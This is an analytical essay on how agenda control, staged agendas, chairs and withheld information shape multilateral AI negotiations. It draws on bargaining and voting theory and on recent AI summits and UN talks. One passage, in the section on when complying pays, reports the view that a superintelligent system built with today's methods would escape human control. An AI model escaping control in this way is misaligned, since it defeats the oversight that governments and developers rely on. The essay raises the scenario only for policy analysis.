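# Agenda Control and Restricted Information in Multilateral AI Negotiations: Effects on Cooperation

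## What the parties negotiate over and what can go wrong

In multilateral AI negotiations, three or more governments, sometimes joined by AI companies, try to agree on how to develop and use artificial intelligence. Subjects range from shared testing standards to rules for autonomous weapons. In all such talks, someone decides what the parties discuss and in what order, and the parties withhold some of what they know and could offer. Both practices affect whether the parties reach an agreement and whether they keep it. Most of the theory comes from research on trade, arms control and bargaining that long predates AI negotiations.

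A limit on the most advanced AI systems is a hard case. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes one on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers the risk of human extinction from current AI development unacceptably high. The paper calls on states to build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work, and later use them for a worldwide halt, which might have to last for decades.

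Suppose five states consider agreeing not to train any model with more than a set amount of computing power. All five governments think an unrestrained race is dangerous, so each would rather everyone comply than nobody. But a state that secretly trains a larger model while the other four hold back gains a military and commercial lead. All five governments therefore know before signing that each state does best if it alone breaks the limit and worst if it alone keeps it.

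### Reaching an agreement and keeping it

The five states may never agree on terms, or they may agree and then fail to comply. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, treats the first as a bargaining problem and the second as an enforcement problem, and argues that nearly every attempt at international cooperation faces both, in that order. Earlier scholars tended to sort issues by type, treating arms limits as a problem of cheating and radio frequencies as a problem of coordination. Fearon objects that an arms treaty can always be written in many ways, and states must agree on one before anyone can cheat on it.

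A bargaining problem exists when several possible agreements would each leave every party better off than no agreement, but the parties rank those agreements differently. The limit on computing power could have a high or low threshold, cover or exempt military projects, and give inspectors access to every data center or only to the largest. Any single threshold would also bind the parties unequally. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A state with few chips gives up little under a cap and may care more about access to other countries' models. The parties could try a package deal, which settles several issues together so that a gain on one can offset a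 loss on another. But each government has a reason to conceal the least it would accept, because the others will offer poor terms to a state that admits it would take them.

The enforcement problem begins once the parties have agreed. Each is then tempted to defect by breaking the agreement or not doing its share while the others comply. There is no world government to punish defectors, so the other parties have to do it themselves.

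Past negotiations may mislead us about which of the two problems causes more trouble. Fearon cites a good deal of research in which fear of cheating hardly appears as an obstacle, including a study of the 1978 Bonn economic summit. But Fearon argues that states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they expect to collapse, so the negotiations available for study are mostly those in which the parties already thought they could enforce the result. Where they do not think so, he expects talks about how to make monitoring possible, vague agreements that serve other political purposes, or no talks at all. A vague declaration on AI is therefore weak evidence about what governments want. They may share an interest in limits that nobody yet knows how to monitor, or they may have no such shared interest.

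### When complying pays

Game theorists usually model the enforcement problem as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the simplest version, two parties, A and B, each choose whether to comply or defect in every period. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A party gets 5 if it defects while the other complies (conventionally called T, for temptation), 3 if both comply (R, for reward), 1 if both defect (P, for punishment), and 0 if it complies alone (S). If the parties play only once, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3.

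Repetition can change this, because defecting today may leave a party worse off later. How much this deters the party depends on its discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values the next period relative to the present one. A payoff of 3 next year is worth 3δ today, and the same payoff the year after is worth 3δ². *Discounted Repeated Games*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, works through these payoffs for grim trigger, a strategy of complying until anyone defects and then defecting forever.

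A party that always complies, facing another that does the same, receives

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A party that defects now receives T once and P in every period after that:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the payoffs in the table, δ must be at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. At δ = 0.6 a party earns 7.5 by complying and 6.5 by defecting. At δ = 0.4 it earns 5 by complying and about 5.7 by defecting, so the agreement fails. Parties must be more patient when the temptation to defect is larger. When Jackson and colleagues raise T from 5 to 10, the threshold rises to 7/9, or about 0.78.

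The threat behind grim trigger is credible because neither party can gain by returning to compliance alone once both are defecting. For the same reason, permanent mutual defection is also stable, however patient the parties are, so a δ above the threshold makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. S does not appear in the formula because a party planning a breach never expects to receive it, though fear of receiving it may well keep a government from complying at all.

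The formula also rests on two assumptions that may not hold for AI. The first is that each side sees the other's move before the next period. Late or doubtful detection makes restraint harder to sustain. The second is that the game continues after a breach. Barnett and Scher describe a scenario in which the US government races ahead and tries to turn its lead in AI into a decisive advantage over everyone else. If a defector could gain such an advantage, the others could not punish it afterwards, and complying would not be the better choice however patient the parties were.

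The same two writers, however, expect that a superintelligent system built with today's methods would by default escape human control. A government that believed this would expect to gain nothing by building one alone. Its T would be lower than its R, so it would want to comply as long as the others did. Each government's payoffs depend on what it believes about the technology, so the five states may not be playing the same game.

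Cooperation is harder with five parties than with two. Each party can hope that the other four's restraint will keep the world safe enough while it secretly continues training, and the more parties there are, the less any one of them seems to matter. It is also harder to punish only the party that defected. If the others respond to a breach by abandoning the limit, they also hurt the states that complied. A narrower penalty, such as cutting off the defector's chip supply, requires them to know who defected and to agree on who bears the burden, which each would rather leave to the others.

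### Why a long future can delay a deal

Parties that care about the future keep agreements more easily, as the formula above implies. Fearon adds that the same concern can make an agreement harder to reach.

In Fearon's model, two states can choose between two deals, x and y, on a scale from 0 to 1. One state prefers x and the other prefers y, but both prefer either deal to none. Each holds out until one concedes, and until then they bear costs of c₁ and c₂ per unit of time for having no agreement. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the agreed terms. Fearon measures patience with a discount rate r, which, unlike δ, is lower for more patient states. When r is close to zero, the future counts for almost as much as the present.

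The prize for holding out successfully is the difference between the two deals over all future time, (x − y)/r. As r shrinks the prize grows, while conceding tomorrow becomes hardly worse than conceding today. Both states therefore hold out longer. If they do not settle at once, the expected time until they agree is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

Fearon gives an example in which the better deal is worth 20% more to a state than the worse one (x = 1, y = 0 and both costs equal to 5). With a discount rate of 10% a year, the expected delay is one year, and the states have a 63% chance of agreeing within that year. By the same formula, the expected delay is two years at a rate of 5% and ten years at a rate of 1%. These delays are for the slowest of the model's possible equilibria.

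The length of the agreement has a similar effect. The longer the gains from cooperation will last, the more reason each side has to fight over its share, so five states should find it easier to agree on a six-month pause than on a halt lasting decades. But a short horizon also weakens the incentive to comply, since a government that expects a rival to build a decisive system within a year has little reason to haggle over terms or to keep to them.

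Fearon then assumes that each state knows how much it loses by going without a deal, but not how much the other loses. The state that loses less holds out longer, which proves that it can bear the delay. Merely saying so would be cheap talk, a statement that a state can make without losing anything and that binds nobody. The expected delay is about 1/r, so it again grows as the future matters more. Here private information causes the delay, because neither side knows which of them is in the stronger position.

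The model may carry over only partly to AI, since it has only two states and two possible deals. Fearon acknowledges the limits of allowing only two deals. If the parties can make any offer they like and know each other's costs, standard theory predicts that they will agree at once, however patient they are. If they can make any offer but have private information, the theory allows both quick settlements and long standoffs. Negotiators can adjust a limit on computing power in small steps, which ought to help. But each new offer may need the consent of ministries, armed forces and companies at home, and Fearon suggests that this kind of domestic difficulty is why real negotiators often hold out over a few fixed positions. He predicts costly standoffs in some, but not all, cases where patient states would all gain from a deal.

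### Control of the agenda and of information

Three arrangements recur in multilateral talks and bear on both problems. The first is agenda control, the power to decide which issues the parties discuss, in what order, and which proposals they decide on. The party, host or chair that holds this power is the agenda setter. An agenda setter may choose the second arrangement, a staged agenda, which settles some issues, or some level of commitment, before others. For example, the five states might first agree to report their largest training runs to one another and take up a cap only when the reporting works. Many forums also have the third, a consensus rule, under which any party can block a decision. Every party then has at least the power to keep issues off the agenda. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how Russia used this power at a November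 2026 conference in Geneva on conventional weapons, where it first blocked the agenda and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report.

In a confidential bilateral channel, two parties to a wider negotiation talk privately. The two states with the most computing power might agree on a threshold this way and then bring it to the other three. Two negotiators have fewer interests to reconcile than five. They can also reach a side deal, an agreement that the others do not know about or cannot read.

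Limits on information sharing are the most common of the three arrangements. A government or company may not disclose how many chips it has, what its models can do, or which safety tests they failed. It may have good commercial and military reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. But withholding this information also helps it bluff during negotiations and can hide a breach of the agreement afterwards.

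The effects of secrecy depend on who is kept uninformed. When negotiators share positions and drafts with each other but not with the public, they can try out a concession without an immediate attack at home, but voters lose the chance to object in time. Keeping information from the other parties makes bargaining harder in the way Fearon describes, because the others cannot tell a firm position from a bluff. Secrecy towards inspectors affects enforcement most directly. Grim trigger deters a breach only if somebody notices it, so a state that can keep inspectors away from its data centers has much less reason to fear punishment.

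A party can be open to one of these audiences and closed to another. Under a US executive order of June 2026, AI developers may voluntarily give the federal government access to certain models up to 30 days before release, and the process for designating those models is classified. The government can thus learn things that the public does not. Tanner and colleagues report that participants at a policy dialogue the following month complained that they could see little of how the leading AI companies manage risk. These participants suggested separating what a company should tell the public from what it should tell institutions and evaluators. The dialogue itself restricted information in a different way, as its organizers published the remarks without the speakers' names.

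### Where governments negotiate over AI

As of December 2026, governments discuss AI in many forums. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all 193 member states and meets next in New York in May 2027. A separate series of AI summits continues in Geneva in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). Tanner and colleagues also list the G7, which brought AI executives to its leaders' lunch in June 2026, and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, which China is hosting this year. China is building a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries have signed, and the United States leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories focused on supply chains for chips and minerals. UN-backed talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended in November with a decision to keep talking, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on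 AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The United States and China have a bilateral "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Their presidents agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The G20's leaders meet in Miami in December, where the American hosts planned to press the other members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*.

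## Who decides what is discussed

Even under a consensus rule, somebody has to write the text that the parties accept or reject. The writer's influence over the result depends largely on how many parties must agree and what happens if they do not.

### One offer, yes or no

The standard model of agenda control comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), a study of how American communities set public budgets. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a level of spending and the residents vote yes or no. If a majority votes no, spending falls back to a level set by law, which may be zero. The official wants to spend as much as possible, knows what every resident would accept, and is the only one who can propose.

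Each resident has an ideal level of spending and likes other levels less the further they are from it. A resident votes yes if the proposal is at least as good as the fallback. The official therefore proposes the highest level that would still win half the votes. The resident in the middle may want to spend much less, but cannot vote for that amount.

A bad fallback helps the official. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that needs the approval of three residents to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more they will agree to pay for a new one, and if it is bad enough, the department can win approval for more than any of them wants to spend. Residents may even be better off if the official can spend a modest amount without asking them, because the official can then no longer threaten to leave them with nothing. The model also predicts that, other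 things equal, Oregon school districts with large budgets in 1916 should later spend less than those with small ones, because the fallback was roughly a district's 1916 budget plus 6% a year. Romer and Rosenthal were still preparing a test of this when they published.

To apply the model to an AI agreement, suppose the strictness of a rule is a point on a line, where 0 means no rule. Three parties, A, B and C, have ideal points of 2, 5 and 8. Each accepts any proposal at least as close to its ideal as 0 is. A's ideal is 2 away from 0, so A accepts anything up to 4. Likewise, B accepts anything up to 10 and C anything up to 16.

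| Party that makes the proposal | Outcome under consensus | Outcome under majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| A (ideal 2) | 2 | 2 |
| B (ideal 5) | 4 | 5 |
| C (ideal 8) | 4 | 8 |

Under consensus, nothing above 4 can pass because A would reject it. A proposes its own ideal, 2, and the others agree because they prefer it to 0. B and C both want a stricter rule than A will accept, so each proposes 4. Under majority rule, a proposer needs only one other vote. B can get its ideal, 5, with C's support. C can get 8 with B's support, since 8 is closer to B's ideal than 0 is.

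Agenda control therefore matters less under consensus, where the choice of proposer moves the outcome by 2 points instead of 6. If a fourth party joined that wanted no rule, every outcome under consensus would be 0, whoever wrote the text. Under majority rule, the other parties could in principle outvote it. But a state can usually decline to join a treaty it dislikes, and B might not want to be bound to 8 while A stayed outside.

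The fallback also affects what C can get. If the parties already had a weak rule at 1, A would accept nothing above 3, so C could get only 3 under consensus. If the existing rule were at 2, A would be content and would block any change. But if a serious accident made A more afraid of going without a rule, and so willing to accept anything up to 5, C could get 5 even though nobody's view of the ideal rule had changed.

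Romer and Rosenthal leave out much of what diplomats do, including trading votes and bargaining over several rounds. A could refuse 4 and ask for 3 if it believed that C would rather write another draft than leave without an agreement. The threat of no agreement works best when a meeting is about to end and the next one is far off, as on the last day of an annual summit.

### Several issues at once

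Governments negotiating over AI seldom bargain over a single issue. Suppose three parties, A, B and C, must choose one priority for joint work: safety testing, access to chips, or aid for poorer countries. A ranks them in that order. B prefers chips, then aid, then testing, and C prefers aid, then testing, then chips. Two of the three parties prefer testing to chips, two prefer chips to aid, and two prefer aid to testing, so every option loses to one of the others in a majority vote.

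The chair can now decide the result by choosing the order of the votes. To get testing, the chair first holds a vote between chips and aid, which chips wins, and then a vote between chips and testing, which testing wins. Starting with a different pair produces a different winner.

According to Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I*, McKelvey (1976) showed in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that once such cycles exist, a series of majority votes can lead to any outcome. That includes outcomes that every voter likes less than some available alternative. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, reached a similar conclusion under fairly weak assumptions about what voters want.

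The theorem describes what a chair could do if everyone voted honestly on each pair of options, without looking ahead to later votes. Feld, Grofman and Miller argue in *Limits on Agenda Control* that such control is significantly limited. In their geometrical analysis, moving a vote towards the center of the voters' positions is much easier than moving it away, so plausible agendas will probably lead to outcomes near the center. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) took a more practical approach and concluded that controlling the agenda alone can sometimes control a group's decision, though its authors did not yet know the limits of that control.

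A consensus rule prevents this kind of manipulation because any party can block a change that would leave it worse off. In the example above, the parties could never move from one priority to another, since each change would hurt at least one of them. But order still matters, because the first acceptable option the parties adopt is hard to replace. A chair therefore gains from introducing a favored text early.

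AI forums rarely decide by majority vote, so McKelvey's theorem applies to few of them today. It is more relevant to proposals to end deadlock by allowing votes. Voting would weaken the parties that block agreements, but it would also give whoever runs the meeting much more power over the result.

### What a chair knows and controls

In the consensus example, C needs to know that A will accept 4. If C guesses that A will accept 5, A refuses the proposal and no rule is adopted. But A has good reason to hide its limit, and this problem of private information gets worse as more parties join.

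Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, argues that governments give power to chairs partly because negotiating parties conceal their real positions from one another. Each delegation tells the chair privately what it could and could not accept. The chair can then see agreements that the parties cannot see for themselves, and can write a single draft to replace their competing proposals. A chair also keeps the agenda short enough to negotiate. Tallberg expects talks without a chair to stall over too many issues, or to break down even when there is a deal that everyone would prefer to no deal.

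A chair's other main resource is control of procedure. The chair decides how often the parties meet, whether they meet all together or in small groups, and whether they work from one draft or several. The chair also sums up what they have agreed. The United Nations explains in *The Chair's Activities in Guiding the Work of a Committee* that a conference is not in session until the chair says so and cannot begin discussing an item without the chair's permission.

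A chair can also use the same knowledge and powers for its own benefit. In Tallberg's theory, the chair first helps the parties find the agreements that capture all the available gains, then promotes the one it likes best. In the example, 2, 3 and 4 would all pass under consensus. If C is the chair and has learned A's limit in confidence, it can propose exactly 4. A chair from A's government would propose 2. Either chair could truthfully say that its text was acceptable to everyone.

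A would be unwise to confide in C if it expected this. Walker and Biedenkopf (2020), in *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, find that the chairs of climate negotiations can mediate only when negotiators trust them. Negotiators give up some control when they think the chair is competent and acting in everyone's interest. A chair that exploits what negotiators tell it may therefore get a better deal once but be told less in later negotiations.

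Tallberg expects the decision rule to limit chairs in the same way as in the worked example. A chair has fewer possible agreements to choose from under unanimity than under majority voting. How the parties choose a chair should matter too. When governments take turns as chair, each tolerates some self-interest in the others because its own turn will come. When they elect a chair from among themselves, they can pick a state with moderate or weak views on the subject, or appoint two chairs who watch each other. A chair who is an official of an international organization is less likely to favor one government, but may favor the organization's own aims.

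### Do chairs really tilt the result?

Most of the evidence comes from the European Union. Its member governments take six-month turns holding the Presidency, which chairs meetings of their ministers. Many earlier scholars doubted that holding it gave a government much influence. They pointed out that the Presidency cannot formally propose laws, that it inherits most of its agenda, and that the other governments expect it to be neutral.

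Tallberg, in *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union*, tests the theory on six negotiations under the German, Finnish, French, Swedish and Danish Presidencies between 1999 and 2002. Tallberg reconstructs each negotiation from documents and interviews, then asks whether it would have ended the same way under a government with different aims. In all six, the chair made agreement easier and moved the result towards its own preferences. Two cases concern the agenda itself: Finland's plan for EU policy in the north of Europe, and a directive on recycling cars under the German Presidency. Governments in the chair gave favored subjects extra meetings and a place in their official program, while giving awkward ones little time or dropping them from the list of decisions.

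Six cases are too few to establish how often this happens. Tallberg chose negotiations in which the chair held a clear and fairly extreme position, because its influence would be easier to see there. Such a chair also has to move the others further, which makes success harder. Thomson's *The council presidency in the European Union*, which draws on broader evidence, also finds that EU decisions significantly favor the government that holds the chair when they are adopted.

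The EU, however, is an unusual place to negotiate because it has few members, which are similar and have worked together for decades. *Comparative perspectives* (Tallberg, 2006) examines whether chairs also matter in security, trade and environmental talks, relying mainly on other scholars' accounts. The 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen broke down, but the parties agreed a year later in Cancún. According to *The ‘power of process’*, states' power and interests had hardly changed between the two summits, and better management by the host and the UN explains much of the difference.

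Häge (2017) distinguishes two meanings of agenda-setting, the power to make proposals and the power to decide which subjects get attention. Romer and Rosenthal's official has the power to make proposals. A government that hosts an AI summit has both powers, but its influence over attention may be greater, since it can choose the theme, the program and the guests long before anyone sees a draft.

### The AI summits

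Four governments hosted the main AI summits between 2023 and early 2026, and each gave its meeting a different purpose.

| Summit | Host's theme | Who signed the main texts |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, UK, November 2023 | Safety of the most advanced models | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders' text: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' text: 27 countries and the EU. China signed neither |
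| Paris, February 2025 | "Action", with an emphasis on public benefit and investment | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or the UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | "Impact", with an emphasis on development and access | Nearly 90 countries and organizations, including the United States, the UK and China |

The British government invited China to the first day of the Bletchley Park summit, where China signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. On the second day, Britain brought together a smaller group of governments and companies, without China, who agreed that governments should help test new models before release. This also suited Britain, which was setting up a public institute to do such testing.

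South Korea and Britain ran the Seoul summit together. China did not join the online leaders' session but attended the ministers' meeting the next day. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised that by the next summit, in France, they would publish plans for managing severe risks from their models.

France then chose a wider agenda that gave safety much less prominence. President Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. The British government refused to sign the final statement, saying that it lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The United States also refused, and its vice president warned the summit against excessive regulation. A year later, India put development and wider access to AI at the center and won British and American support for a voluntary declaration.

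These hosts behaved much as Tallberg would expect. Each promoted a theme that served its own interests, and the others tolerated it, as they might when governments take turns hosting. But this series of summits is a weaker test than the comparison of Copenhagen with Cancún, because the parties' interests changed. A new US administration opposed to AI regulation took office three weeks before the Paris summit. Hosts also volunteer, so a government that already wants to change the subject may be more likely to host.

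The summits also differ from the worked example in that a government that dislikes the text can decline to sign it. A host can therefore write a stronger statement and accept fewer signatures, or a weaker one and collect more. The number of signatures also depends on who is invited. The 28 countries that signed in Britain were nearly all the governments it had invited, whereas many of the countries represented in Paris did not sign. The rise from 28 signatories to nearly 90 is therefore poor evidence that governments were moving closer to agreement on AI risk.

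Changing the theme may also make promises harder to enforce. The companies had made commitments in Seoul that were due by the Paris summit, but the French government did not have to make reviewing them a central item. A party that has not kept its word benefits if the next host wants to discuss something else. A host can guard against this by giving a task to a body that outlasts the meeting. Britain did so at Bletchley Park by commissioning a scientific report on AI safety, and the experts who wrote it published new editions before the Paris and New Delhi summits.

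### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly set the limits of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in advance, and no single host's interests determine its theme. The 2025 resolution that created the Dialogue covers only non-military uses of AI, so a co-chair could not put military AI on the agenda even if most governments wanted to discuss it.

Within those limits the co-chairs had considerable discretion. They were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, two small states that are not leading developers of AI. Tallberg expects governments to make this kind of choice when they want to stop a chair from favoring itself. The two ambassadors held months of consultations and received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked capacity-building first, which means helping poorer countries get the skills and computing power to use AI. Most of the other groups that responded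 ranked safety first.

The co-chairs had no neutral way to combine those rankings. Counting every submission equally would favor companies, academics and civil society groups, which could send in many more submissions than 193 governments could. Counting only submissions from governments, which lead the process, would favor capacity-building. The draft list of themes on the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* site began with AI's opportunities and its social and economic effects, then capacity-building, then safety. The order may mean little, but the co-chairs also had only two days in Geneva in July 2026 to divide among the themes.

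The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on September 8. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), it identifies areas of broad convergence and remaining gaps, and the protection of children stands out among its recurring themes. A summary is useful to a chair under a consensus rule because governments do not have to approve each line. The co-chairs can report that views are converging, and no single state can strike out the sentence, but no government has committed itself to what the summary contains.

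The next co-chairs will have less freedom. The Center on International Cooperation expects them to work towards common understandings on priority areas at the second Dialogue, on May 3 and 4, 2027. It also points out that the broad membership that gives the UN process its legitimacy makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. The same difficulty arises in the worked example when a fourth party joins that would most prefer no rule.

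### Leaving out what divides the parties

Excluding military AI probably helped governments create the Dialogue. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, and the major military powers probably would not have accepted it if it had opened their weapons programs to discussion by 193 states. The exclusion also let delegates spend their time on subjects where they had a realistic chance of agreeing, such as child safety.

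Critics of such exclusions worry that the most important talks will move to places where most countries have no voice. The agreement between the American and Chinese presidents on human involvement in military decisions is an example of what they fear, since the other 191 UN members had no part in it. But it is hard to blame the Dialogue's mandate for this, because the two governments might well have preferred to talk alone anyway. The mandate also did not push autonomous weapons out of the UN. Governments had already been discussing them in a separate UN-backed forum in Geneva for more than a decade.

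An exclusion is better judged by whether the parties can settle the remaining issues separately. Governments can agree on how to protect children from chatbots without deciding anything about missiles. But a limit on training the most powerful models would not work if it covered only civilian data centers, because a government could move the work to a military one. Each state would have to wonder whether its rivals were doing so, and the Dialogue could not discuss the question. Any serious limit on computing power would therefore need a wider mandate than the Dialogue has, or a different forum.

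Excluding an issue from negotiations rules out some deals, even when that issue could be settled separately. A government that would accept stricter civilian rules in return for a concession on military AI cannot propose that deal in a forum limited to one of the two subjects.

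## Staged agendas: which issues and how much first

Even when parties are free to discuss several subjects, they must decide whether to settle them together or one at a time. They also choose how much to commit to at first and how many governments to start with. Choices that help them reach an agreement can also make it harder to keep.

### Issues that fail alone

Suppose A, B and C decide by consensus. Issue X would give A access to advanced chips that B makes. Issue Y would let B inspect A's data centers. The table shows what each party gains or loses compared with no agreement.

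| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X alone** | 6 | −2 | 1 | 5 |
| **Y alone** | −2 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| **X and Y** | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| **X, Y and Z** | −1 | 8 | 6 | 13 |

B blocks X because it would lose 2, and A blocks Y for the same reason. Combining X and Y in one package leaves all three parties better off. Negotiation scholars call this issue linkage.

The parties could not get the same result by adopting X this year and Y next year. Once X was in force, A would have 6, and adding Y would reduce that to 4. A would then have a reason to block Y, and B would expect this and refuse X. Diplomats often deal with this by declaring that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. They can then discuss X in March and Y in June without either taking effect alone.

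Adding issue Z, a limit on military AI worth −5 to A and 4 each to B and C, raises the joint gain from 10 to 13 but leaves A at −1, so A blocks the whole package. B and C could drop Z or compensate A. If each gave A something worth 2.5, A, B and C would end with 4, 5.5 and 3.5, and none would be worse off than with X and Y alone. Governments seldom pay each other so directly, though aid or market access may serve the same purpose.

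B and C could also propose a weaker version of Z. A would lose 4 from Z at 80% of its full strength, exactly what A gains from X and Y. If the only alternative were no agreement, A would accept X and Y together with a Z slightly weaker than this. But if X and Y were already in force, A would keep that gain without accepting Z, so it would block even a very weak version. A therefore wants to settle X and Y first, while C would rather offer all three issues together. As in the agenda-setter model, the outcome depends heavily on what happens if A refuses.

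Linkage can also help the parties keep an agreement. Suppose A stops the inspections but still receives chips. A gets 6 instead of 4 for one period, then 0 once B notices and cuts off the chips. By the formula for grim trigger, A complies if its discount factor δ is at least (6 − 4) / (6 − 0), or one third. This works only if B can withdraw what it gave. If B delivered all the chips in the first month, or handed over a model that A could copy, B would have nothing left to threaten A with.

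### Packages in theory and in the laboratory

Computer scientists have studied packages to design software that negotiates for its owner. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2011) compares three procedures for two such agents: bundling all the issues, settling them separately at the same time, or settling them one after another. Each issue is a pie to divide, and the agents may value the pies differently. They take turns making offers, the pies shrink with every round, and after a deadline neither agent gets anything.

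Fatima and colleagues prove that neither agent does worse with the package than with the other two procedures. The package also captures every possible gain from trade, which the others may not. When agents settle issues one after another, the later issues also lose value while the agents wait.

In one of their examples, two agents divide three pies. The first agent values them at 1, 2 and 3, and the second at 1, 0.5 and 0.25. There are two rounds, the first agent makes the opening offer, and the pies lose half their value after the first round. If the agents bundle the first two pies and settle the third separately, the first agent ends with 3.75. If they bundle all three, it ends with 5.125, because it can keep the pie it values most and give up only part of the one it values least. The second agent gets 0.875 either way.

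The agent that makes the offer gets the whole benefit of the larger package. If the second agent moved first, the same calculation would give it 1.5 from the full package instead of 1.25, and the first agent would get 3 in both cases. A package can therefore be efficient and still give most parties no reason to prefer it, so they may reasonably ask who will write it.

*Optimal Negotiation of Multiple Issues in Incomplete Information Settings*, a 2004 conference paper by Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, is closer to the example of X, Y and Z. In its model, each agent knows the worst price the other would accept but not its deadline, its patience or how it values outcomes. Negotiating the issues as a package is again never worse than negotiating them separately in parallel. It is no better if both agents care about the issues in the same proportions, because they then have nothing to trade.

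They also prove that agents who could never agree on either of two issues separately may reach a deal when the issues are combined, as with X and Y. But if the agents can agree on one issue and not on another, bundling the two may benefit one agent at the other's expense, or shrink the range of possible deals and hurt both. Two agents may also fail to discover that they want the same package, because neither knows enough about the other. Human negotiators have the same difficulty, which is one reason they confide in a chair.

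In a third study, *An agenda-based framework for multi-issue negotiation* (2004), the agents decide the order of the issues as they bargain. Diplomats do this too, and they can disagree about the order as well as the issues. But all three studies involve only two agents. With three or more parties, a trade that suits two of them can harm a third, which will block it if decisions require consensus.

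Experiments with people partly support the theory. In *Group negotiation*, Thompson, Mannix and Bazerman (1988) had small groups bargain under majority rule or unanimity, with or without an explicit agenda. Groups that needed unanimity were more likely to combine their interests and reach a higher total. Groups with both an agenda and majority rule divided the gains more unequally, and their members more often formed coalitions against the others. The researchers also expected agendas to lower a group's total profit, but the results did not support this.

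A year later, Mannix, Thompson and Bazerman (1989), in *Negotiation in small groups*, gave three-person groups three issues with five possible settlements each, for 125 possible agreements. Groups that took the issues in sequence were less likely to find mutually beneficial agreements than groups that negotiated them as a package. Groups that combined a sequence with majority rule did significantly worse than groups under the other three combinations of agenda and decision rule. An earlier version, *Negotiation in Small Groups* (1987), measured the results in points and found the same pattern. Groups with equal power among members earned no more in total than groups with unequal power.

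The two experiments' results may differ because they compared agendas with different alternatives. The 1988 experiment compared having an agenda with having none, and people without an agenda may well take one issue at a time anyway. In 1989 the alternative was a package, which made the groups consider the issues together.

Both experiments suggest that a fixed order does the most damage under majority rule, where two members can outvote the third on one issue after another. That is mildly reassuring for AI talks, which mostly run by consensus. Diplomats also have longer relationships than members of a laboratory group, so they can repay a concession at a later meeting. But the laboratory groups could agree to any exchange they liked on the spot, while a diplomat who handles data centers may have no authority to offer anything on trade policy.

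### The talks on autonomous weapons

In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons staged their agenda differently. After 13 years of discussion, they agreed to develop the content of an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028 and decide its legal force later.

ABC News reported that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed that the parties start negotiating rules. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, while the United States, Russia and Israel did not, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Løvold, who works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, followed the text through the week.

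| Time | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with every operative part in brackets and "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
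| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Supporters of a treaty gave up something at nearly every step. In return they got a target date and a process that includes Russia and the United States. Russia's head of delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized any "negotiations", so the alternative may have been no mandate. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

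Postponing the question of legal force could also make it easier to answer. A government may refuse to be bound by rules that nobody has written, but accept them once it sees that they exempt its missile defenses. If the drafters agree on which weapons the rules cover and what human control requires, that work will be useful in any later treaty, even one that other countries adopt without Russia.

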